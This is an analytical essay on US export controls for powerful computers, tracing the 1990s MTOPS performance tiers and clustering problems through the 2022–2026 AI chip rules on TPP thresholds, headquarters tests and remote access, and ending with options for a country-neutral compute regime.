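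In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State, Energy or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Congress also told Commerce to check on these computers after delivery.

These checks could confirm a computer's location but not how it was being used. Experts at the US nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide a computer's real purpose. Inspectors could check the machine's internal records for evidence of it, but this would be expensive and intrusive and would require specialists. China refused to allow visits until June 1998. Britain, France and Germany also kept American inspectors out, but did the checks themselves and sent the results to the US government.

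### Why the limits kept rising

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in about six years:

| Announced | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit for military buyers rose to 6,500 MTOPS in 1999. In August 2000 the government stopped setting a separate limit for them, and in January 2001 it merged tier 2 into tier 1.

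The most basic reason for these increases was that ordinary chips got faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, a shop in Moscow would have needed a US licence to import many of them. The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS reflected a particular product, a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which had roughly that rating.

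Computer companies also lobbied hard for looser controls, including during the 1992 election campaign, and Clinton had significant support from high-technology firms in California. A manager at Sun Microsystems, which made workstations, told Congress in 1994 that the company's products had an average life of only 18 months. A licence review lasting several months could therefore take up much of a product's time on the market. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured trade, estimated that American companies were losing $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the remaining controls.

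The companies' predictions were not always reliable. In 2001 an industry coalition asked the government to raise the limit, and officials told Congress that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available by early 2002, naming ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only Unisys was producing such a server by May 2002. Commerce Department officials said they had not done a formal study of foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally.

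The United States also made this change, which its companies wanted, without waiting for the other Wassenaar members to agree to a higher limit, even though it had complained the most about weak discipline in the new regime. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make it harder to reach agreement on other controls.

### Could buyers get the machines elsewhere?

The companies' best argument was foreign availability. Under US law, foreign availability exists when buyers can get similar goods from other countries without restriction, in large enough quantities to make an American control ineffective. In that case, American companies lose sales and the control does not improve security.

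In 1998 the evidence for this was weak. GAO found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated foreign sales of high-performance computers, and that the main competitors were in Japan and Germany, which had similar controls. US officials believed China had built a computer of about 2,500 MTOPS and India one of about 2,000. One official said Russia had never managed more than 2,000. All three countries made their machines in small quantities. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction.

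The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. It argued that American computers were on sale all over the world, and that controls could not stop some of them from being resold to forbidden buyers. This argument is stronger than the one from foreign availability, because a control can fail even when only one country makes the good, provided that enough people own it and can resell it.

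The two sides also disagreed about the effects of a US refusal to sell. In 1990 Cray Research applied to sell India a supercomputer. The deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review, and India built its own machine and began to compete with Cray. The industry saw this as an example of the serious harm licensing could do. Supporters of controls answered that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have needed to build a computer if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere. Both claims could be true, since a refusal can delay a buyer and also create a competitor.

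### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers could also avoid the limits by linking many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. Each computer works on part of a problem, so the cluster can do work that would otherwise need a supercomputer.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit for a single computer in tier 3 was then 28,000. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that controlling individual machines while ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

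A cluster was not a perfect substitute for a supercomputer, however. Officials at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match the capabilities of a single high-performance computer. The State Department nevertheless argued in 2002 that clustering had made effective control impossible. This was an overstatement, because a control that forces a weapons laboratory to use slower and more awkward equipment still has some effect.

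### Johnston's charge of drift

Johnston thought American policy was drifting. During the Cold War, export controls had a clear purpose, which was to contain the Soviet Union. Afterwards the United States wanted both to promote exports and to prevent proliferation, and it never decided which mattered more when they conflicted. Some officials worked to remove obstacles to exports while others worked to stop dangerous sales. Without an urgent threat, the first group won almost every argument until the Russian and Chinese cases became public in 1997.

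He preferred to judge exports case by case, with short deadlines and a right of appeal to the president, rather than return to the old limits. He thought the ten-day review that Congress introduced in 1997 was a reasonable compromise.

The case for looser controls rested largely on a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford University, which the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. They argued that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. Trying to control them anyway, they said, would burden an important industry and make the government's other controls less credible. After the government adopted the new limits, the number of licences issued fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

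GAO criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. The researchers assumed that owners would start replacing their machines after about two years, and that manufacturers would then lose track of the old ones. They thought preventing this would cost too much, but did not calculate how much.

The researchers were right about the direction of change, since by 2004 an ordinary desktop could reach 7,000 MTOPS. They may have been wrong about the date, and a few years' delay can matter to a weapons programme. Johnston's criticism also holds up. The old limits could not have lasted, but the government raised them without first working out what it wanted to prevent. In 2000 and 2002, the auditors found that officials had not properly assessed the military effects of a higher limit, although Congress had told them to.

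### A new formula in 2006

By early 2001 few people defended MTOPS. The auditors, the Defense Department's science advisers and a CSIS commission had all recommended dropping it. Clinton said before leaving office that he favoured ending controls on these computers, but Congress had written the controls into law. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

The measure was unpopular, and it had become misleading because it overstated the power of systems built from ordinary processors compared with specialised supercomputers. Calculating it sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even then experts could disagree about the result. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which a committee of American industry and government representatives had developed. Wassenaar's members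 accepted it unanimously.

The US control list gives it as:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the highest rate at which each processor can add and multiply floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second. W is the processor's weight, which is 0.9 for a vector processor (one with special hardware for performing the same calculation on long rows of numbers at once) and 0.3 for any other. The result is in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT).

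The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) uses AMD's Opteron, an ordinary server processor, as an example. It runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and performs two operations per cycle, so its speed is 5.2 billion operations a second, or 0.0052 trillion. Multiplying by the weight of 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. A server with four of these processors has an APP of 0.00624 WT.

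In a Cray XT3, a supercomputer that connected processors through Cray's own specialised network, 1,024 of the same processors have an APP of about 1.6 WT. If a buyer instead puts them in 256 servers linked by ordinary Ethernet cables, the APP is still 0.00624 WT. Under the rules, exporters must not add together computers connected by standard networks, so the whole cluster has the same rating as one server.

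This is a sensible rule for exporters, because a company selling a single server cannot know how many others the buyer will connect to it. But the rating is therefore a poor guide to how much computing the buyer can do. The new formula solved the problem of ranking individual machines but not the problem of clusters.

APP also excludes arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. A chip that worked only with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers would have an APP of zero, however fast it was. This suited the scientific simulations that officials were worried about in 2005, but it is poorly suited to AI chips, which do much of their work with shorter numbers. The later American measure, Total Processing Performance, counts those operations too. Wassenaar's computer category still used APP in 2021.

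### Why a fixed performance limit wears out

Faster commercial computers do not raise the computing power that a military task needs. McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce estimates from the Stanford research of the performance that various American military applications required. Simulating a nuclear blast took about 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS. The most demanding task on the list, processing signals from underwater sensors towed behind a ship, took more than 120,000. The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was below both figures in 1996 but above every requirement on the list by 2002.

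The earlier limit might have prevented some of these uses, but the government replaced it with one that let a tier 3 country buy enough computing power for all of them without a licence. Keeping the limit at 7,000 MTOPS would not have worked either, because officials would soon have been trying to license desktop computers. As chips improve, a fixed limit becomes unenforceable, but raising it to follow the market removes the protection against the original danger.

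Even a well-chosen limit is a poor guide to what a particular buyer can do. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray computer of only 958 MTOPS, and a country making its first simple nuclear weapon could manage with personal computers. An Energy Department study in 1998 found that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most. India and Pakistan had just tested nuclear weapons, and the data from those tests made even machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS more useful to them.

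The strongest argument for treating countries differently is that the same computer may be more dangerous in one country than in another, in which case a single limit will be too strict for some buyers or too lenient for others. This argument supports tiers based on evidence about each country's programmes, but the government had not collected that evidence when it created the 1996 tiers.

Evans notes that every export control system assumes that governments can define the goods, know whom to keep them from, and control their movement. All three assumptions caused problems for performance limits on computers. Regular reviews can correct an outdated limit, but they would not have solved the problem of clusters, which required limiting either the total computing power a buyer could assemble or the equipment that connected it. Reviews also depend on good information about the market, and in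 2001 the US government got much of its information from the companies that wanted the limit raised.

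## How US controls on AI chips choose their targets, 2022–2026

In the 1990s, buyers could avoid US limits on fast computers by linking many slower machines that needed no licence. AI developers likewise spread one training run over thousands of chips. Yet when the United States began to control AI chips in October 2022, it again set limits for each chip. Over the next four years it extended the controls to more countries, to companies with Chinese parents, and finally to the computing power those companies rent abroad.

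Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the US government relies heavily on its foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export law to certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory may need a US licence to send a chip to China, even though the chip never enters the United States.

### October 2022: fast chips going to China

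The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and mainly concerned exports to China and Macau, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the rule as an attempt to stop China from acquiring chips and supercomputers that could help it modernise its armed forces.

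The licence requirement for chips depended on the item and the destination. A chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded limits on both its processing performance and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Bandwidth matters because chips that are training a model together must constantly share their results. A manufacturer could therefore keep a chip's full processing performance, reduce its bandwidth and sell it to China without a licence, and Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, did so.

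The rule also contained end-use controls on goods going into supercomputers or advanced chip factories in China, and it restricted what Americans could do even when no American goods were involved. For example, an American engineer might need a licence to help a Chinese factory run a foreign-made machine.

### October 2023: a new measure and a headquarters test

A year later the Bureau closed the bandwidth gap. It dropped the bandwidth limit and kept the limit on processing performance, which it now expressed as Total Processing Performance (TPP):

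TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. L is the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of those lengths gives.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform about 990 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The formula multiplies by the bit length because otherwise a chip like this would score twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

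The limit was a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. On its own, it would have left another gap, because four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each would have been under the limit but together slightly exceeded an H100. The Bureau therefore added a second test, performance density, which is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either limit. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling some chips just below the limits.

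Controlling chips by performance density makes it harder to replace one powerful chip with several small ones made with the same advanced process. It doesn't stop a buyer from using many older chips instead, although these take up more space and use more electricity for the same work.

The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because it had seen Chinese organisations obtain restricted goods through third countries. It chose the 43 by group rather than individually, using groups it already had for national security concerns, missile technology or US arms embargoes, and it exempted close partners in those groups.

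How officials treated an application still depended on the country. They were to presume approval for most of the added countries, but denial for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5).

The most lasting change was the headquarters test, which required a licence to send a chip anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) named China as the concern because of its military modernisation.

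### Who designed the chip?

A Chinese company could also try to get AI chips by designing them itself and having them made by a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry may find it hard to tell what a particular chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) sets out how foundries and chip-packaging companies should check.

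The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the foundry can overcome this presumption if the Bureau has approved the designer, if the designer qualifies as "authorized" under set criteria, or if an approved packaging company takes responsibility for checking the finished chip. In April 2026 the Bureau postponed a deadline for designers in this system.

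The November 2026 rule narrowed these routes for designers from many countries. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, because the category is limited to two groups of countries and Taiwan. An Israeli company without individual approval may therefore have trouble getting its chips made, although Israel is a close American partner.

### January 2025: a licence for every country

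The AI Diffusion Rule went furthest in making the licence requirement universal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added controls on the weights, the learned numerical values, of certain advanced AI models. A licence requirement for these chips and weights applied to every destination, but the Bureau divided the world into three groups:

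| Group | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies and partners | No licence needed, under an exception |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national cap |
| China, Russia and other sensitive countries | Presumption of denial |

This resembled the computer tiers of the 1990s, but with a shorter list of trusted countries. The first group included Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but not Poland, Israel, India or Singapore. It also excluded Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey, though all four had belonged to CoCom.

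Small buyers faced fewer restrictions. Mondaq describes an exception for up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. A university in Brazil could have bought that many without a licence, and the purchase would not have counted towards Brazil's cap.

Large data-centre companies could apply for a general authorisation to build anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could place no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.

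The Biden administration wanted to keep AI from hostile governments, which it said used it for cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but it also wanted to influence where everyone else's computing power was built. These percentages make more sense for the second purpose, since a data centre in Warsaw is not much more likely to leak chips to China than one in Berlin. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that the US not "offshore this critical technology" and that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

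With a worldwide licence requirement, officials would also have known about large exports to every country outside the first group, and smugglers could not have avoided the paperwork by finding a country the rule had missed. Henry Sokolski made the same argument for universal licensing in 1994. But the caps made the rule's ranking of countries obvious, and many governments disliked their place in it.

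### May 2025: the government drops the rule

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau said the rule would burden industry, stifle American innovation and harm relations with countries relegated to "second-tier" status.

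The older controls stayed in force, with their country groups and headquarters test, but the Bureau had abandoned one system without replacing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period of uncertainty about which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, because some of them had only restated existing guidance.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented access to advanced AI chips they could not buy. As controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that sold computing power to Chinese customers, apparently legally. Some chips were probably also smuggled into China, but import figures alone cannot show how many.

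### January 2026: easier sales to China, with conditions

In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less powerful chips to China and Macau. The H200's TPP is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the 2023 limit.

Exporters had to meet several conditions set out in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. They had to certify that American customers had enough supply and that production for China would not use factory capacity needed for American orders. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to prevent unauthorised people from using them remotely.

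Only some of these conditions concern what a buyer might do with the chips. The 50% limit mostly protects American customers, and keeps China's purchases of each product in proportion to theirs. It could let a great many chips through if American demand were high, and would tighten if that demand fell, even if nothing changed in China.

### November 2026: rented computing power

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use without owning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" throughout where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order requires the new term. The controls still apply to the same kinds of chips and servers.

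An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The test combines the item, its end use and the location of the customer's headquarters.

The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. In H100s, this is:

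12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of about 750 chips. VOA's figure of 330 is for newer chips and implies a TPP of about 36,000 each. The same threshold therefore corresponds to fewer chips as they get faster, which is reasonable if the government wants to limit computing power rather than the number of chips.

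Suppose a data centre in Norway has 10,000 H100s and a Chinese company rents 700 of them. That amounts to about 11.1 million TPP, so the control does not apply. If the company rents 800, the total is just over 12.6 million and a licence is necessary. A French company could rent all the rest without one, because the rule counts only computing that serves companies from the listed countries.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the total includes "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads (National Law Review, 2026). Nor can a Chinese company avoid the rule by asking a foreign firm to rent the chips on its behalf. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to it, so it would cover the French company if that company did either. For this reason,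 Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to look beyond their direct customers.

The control can also apply after delivery. If the Norwegian data centre starts with only European customers and later rents 800 of its chips to a Chinese company, the Bureau treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Before selling to a data centre, an exporter must get information about how it checks its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the exporter may have to assume that it serves restricted companies.

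American companies get no exemption from this control for the data centres they run abroad. Before the control was published, The Information had reported that they would be exempt if they blocked users in embargoed countries, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The final version treats operators more equally than the reported plan did, though it still distinguishes between their customers by nationality.

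The threshold is low compared with the size of the most advanced training runs. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, 760 of them would take more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling models. WilmerHale notes that the new threshold is also less than half the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. But that exemption covered shipments to one buyer in a year, so a buyer's total could grow every year, while the new limit applies to the total capacity in use.

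A low threshold has some justification, because the Bureau wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can do useful work with far fewer than 10^26 operations. But the number is hard to judge without knowing which dangerous uses it would prevent. The computer limits of the 1990s had the same problem.

### Five countries between ally and adversary

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. The Bureau says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with a forbidden user. Officials decide each application individually, considering US security, how well the country controls its own exports, and how much it cooperates with the Bureau on enforcement.

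Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers report each month on the chips and their recipients. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. The Bureau introduced the headquarters test in 2023 to restrict Chinese companies, but here it gives American companies an advantage.

The security argument for this exemption is that the US government can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, so the risk may be lower. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local competitors, and the security case for exempting a careless American company would be weaker than the case for exempting a careful Malaysian one.

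The best-known case behind the concern is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. US officials suspect it of passing chips on, but Megaspeed denies diverting any to China. Even if the suspicions are right, they involve only one company, and most of the chips imported by the four South-East Asian countries could be for legal rental. The public evidence for including Brazil is even weaker.

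The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. An earlier press report had named Norway and South Africa as likely targets, but the final list did not include them.

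None of the five countries belongs to Wassenaar, so they had no part in writing its lists either. The United States is now asking them to help enforce controls aimed mainly at China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

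### The case for targeting, and the objections

The official case for the November rule is that advanced AI could help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on or disrupt computer networks, or spread disinformation. Existing controls already restricted sales of the necessary chips to companies from those states, so on this argument, letting the same companies rent the chips would defeat the purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) therefore presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with physical access.

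The second step is convincing to anyone who accepts the controls on sales, because a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is just as useful as one trained on the same chips in Shanghai. But it doesn't follow that the controls on sales should depend on nationality.

The location of a company's headquarters is a crude guide to how dangerous its work is. The rule can require a licence for a Chinese company developing medicines, but not for a French or American company training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Supporters can reply that officials often cannot tell in advance what a general-purpose model will do, so they have to judge the company and the government that might use it. Officials can still approve harmless projects, and the exemption for recommendation systems shows that they are willing to distinguish between some uses. This is a fair defence of treating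 Chinese companies with more suspicion, but not of ignoring dangerous training by everyone else, which export controls were never likely to prevent.

Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States because Chinese AI companies could turn to Chinese chips, giving China's chipmakers more customers and more money for research. The Bureau says it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial uses, and the rule leaves room for licences and small customers. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but its prediction could still be right. India built its own supercomputers when it could not get the Cray machine it wanted.

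The legal objections may prove more immediate. For years the Bureau had said its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. Congress has not enacted it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the Bureau has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

The Bureau wrote the control to require a licence for moving a chip or changing what it does, and it calls such a change an in-country transfer. The control is strongest for new exports, when an American supplier is still shipping the chip to a known buyer. It is weaker for data centres that installed their chips before the rule existed. These must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep providing large amounts of computing power to restricted companies, but WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition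 those licences would lift.

Some companies may also be liable for what they did before November 2026. The Bureau now says that the 2023 controls on chips "for an entity" from China already covered some rentals, including those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting and that companies reasonably thought it was legal. The Bureau replies that the words "for an entity" were always broad enough to cover it. The words can be read that way, but that reading fits poorly with the Bureau's own advice on renting, and companies could hardly have been expected to prefer it.

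The Bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. If so, the next administration, or even this one, could change the targets again.

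### Chipmaking tools and the allies

Controls on chips would be less useful if China could buy the equipment to make equally good chips. The United States cannot withhold that equipment on its own, because companies in Japan and the Netherlands also make essential machines. When it restricted exports of chipmaking tools in October 2022, it risked sending American toolmakers' Chinese customers to foreign competitors.

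In October 2023 the United States added more equipment to its list, apparently to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had introduced, according to *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The United States also tried to limit the harm to allied business, for example by relaxing some restrictions on Americans who worked for companies from closely allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) then tightened controls on chipmaking equipment again and extended American law to more foreign-made goods. Like the quantum and chip controls that governments adopted in parallel in 2024, this alignment happened outside Wassenaar, where Russia could have blocked it.

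For the controls on chipmaking tools to work, allied governments had to restrict the machines that China could not replace, but they did not have to agree on everything else. The remaining differences frustrated members of the US Congress. The MATCH Act, a bill on these controls, would give allies 150 days to align their rules with American ones and would have the United States resort to unilateral controls if they did not. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

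A deadline could speed up negotiations, since allies would know the consequences of delay. It could also repeat the mistake of the Siberian pipeline dispute, when Washington tried to apply its law to European companies after failing to persuade their governments. Japan and the Netherlands already share some of the American concern about China's chip industry, so the comparison is not exact. But they may resist an American list if they have only 150 days to accept it.

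### What triggers each rule

The United States has repeatedly changed which chips, countries and uses its rules cover. But since 2023 it has kept the headquarters test for companies from arms-embargoed countries, even while easing controls on some sales to China. The Diffusion Rule's universal licence requirement never took effect in practice.

| Rule | Item | Destination | Headquarters | End use | Review policy or exemption |
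|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips above limits on performance and bandwidth; chipmaking tools | Mainly China and Macau | Not the main test for chips | Supercomputers and advanced chip factories | Licence required |
| October 2023 | Chips above limits on TPP or performance density | China, Macau and 43 other countries | D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates | Wider supercomputer and chip factory controls | Denial presumed for D:5 and Macau; approval for most others |
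| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Advanced chips and weights of certain AI models | Every country | Also affected eligibility for exceptions | Conditions on authorised data centres | Exempt allies, national caps, or presumed denial |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | Chips presumed to be for data centres | Depends on the export | Affects which chip designers qualify | Data-centre use presumed | Foundry can overcome the presumption |
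| January 2026 | H200-class and less powerful chips | China and Macau | Existing test remains | Checks on remote users | Case by case, with a 50% volume limit |
| November 2026, data centres | Advanced chips and servers | Anywhere | Customer from a D:5 country or Macau | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power | Case by case; recommendation systems exempt |
| November 2026, five countries | Advanced chips and servers | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | US companies exempt if suppliers report | Any | Case by case |

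## What a country-neutral rule for AI compute would contain

Current US chip rules depend heavily on where the buyer has its headquarters. A country-neutral rule would have to depend on something else, such as the chip, the buyer's conduct or the training run. Governments could copy Wassenaar and agree on a common list of chips. They could license any buyer who meets published conditions. Or they could all accept the same duties for large training runs, including runs by their own companies. Parts of each design already exist in laws, abandoned rules and research proposals.

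### A shared chip list

If governments copied Wassenaar, they would agree on which chips to control, and each would license its own exports and tell the others which ones it refused. Wassenaar's own measure of computer speed is poorly suited to AI chips, so they could start from the EU's chip entries, which name no country.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar list as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop training runs above an agreed size. An international council would set the technical thresholds and maintain the list, and national agencies would issue the licences. The paper treats Wassenaar as a possible starting point while governments are not ready for a binding treaty. But Wassenaar has no inspectors and China is outside it, so the paper concludes that a version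 for AI "would need to evolve into a much stronger regime".

The reporting rules would need to change too. Wassenaar members must report refused exports only when the buyer is outside the regime, so if China and the United Arab Emirates joined an AI version, the United States could refuse both of them chips without telling anyone. The new regime would therefore have to require reports of refused sales between members. It would also have to treat AI chips as sensitive goods, so that members had to report approving a sale that another member had refused.

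The consensus rule would be another weakness. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared Wassenaar with four agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to draw lessons for AI. It found that consensus can cause gridlock and make an agreement slow to adapt. That would be a serious problem for a chip list, which needs frequent updates.

A shared list would not cover a company that trains a model in its own country on chips it bought there, or one that rents computing power abroad, unless members added rules for these cases. As under Wassenaar, members could also refuse every Chinese buyer and approve every buyer from an allied country.

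### A licence for any buyer who meets the conditions

Another approach is to keep the chip list but limit officials' discretion. The exporting government would publish its conditions and grant a licence to any buyer who met them. The conditions could cover security (protecting chips and models from theft), reporting (where the chips are and who uses them) and use (no work on biological weapons, for example). A refused buyer would learn which condition it had failed and could correct the problem or appeal. The same conditions would apply to anyone renting a large amount of computing power, to close the rental gap.

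The AI Diffusion Rule's general authorisations for data-centre companies came close to a country-neutral rule. Mondaq describes one programme for companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and another for companies based anywhere except arms-embargoed countries. Both set eligibility requirements and reporting duties, but a Chinese company could not qualify regardless of its conduct.

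In March 2026 US officials considered a broader system. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that a draft rule would require American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The conditions grew with the size of the order, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*:

| Size of installation | Conditions under discussion |
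|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | No licence if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Possible investment in US data centres, or security guarantees |

Companies building clusters of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips might also have had to disclose their business models, according to Capital Brief.

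The draft was more neutral than the Diffusion Rule in that it did not exempt close allies from most restrictions. But it kept the bans on blacklisted countries such as Russia, and some of its conditions, such as investment in American data centres, had little to do with whether a buyer would misuse the chips. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, thought the rule could reduce smuggling to China but worried that the government wanted leverage over its allies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objected that even the lighter rules for small orders would draw low-end buyers around the world into an American regulatory network. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

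A good test of a condition's neutrality is whether a buyer from any country could meet it by changing what it does. A clear, published condition can still fail this test, as "The buyer's government must be a US ally" does, because a Chinese company could not meet it whatever it did. "The buyer must not share computing power with the armed forces" passes, although officials would still have to decide which evidence to believe, and they might trust an Emirati company's records more than a Chinese company's. An independent assessor could reduce that problem, but somebody would have to choose the assessor.

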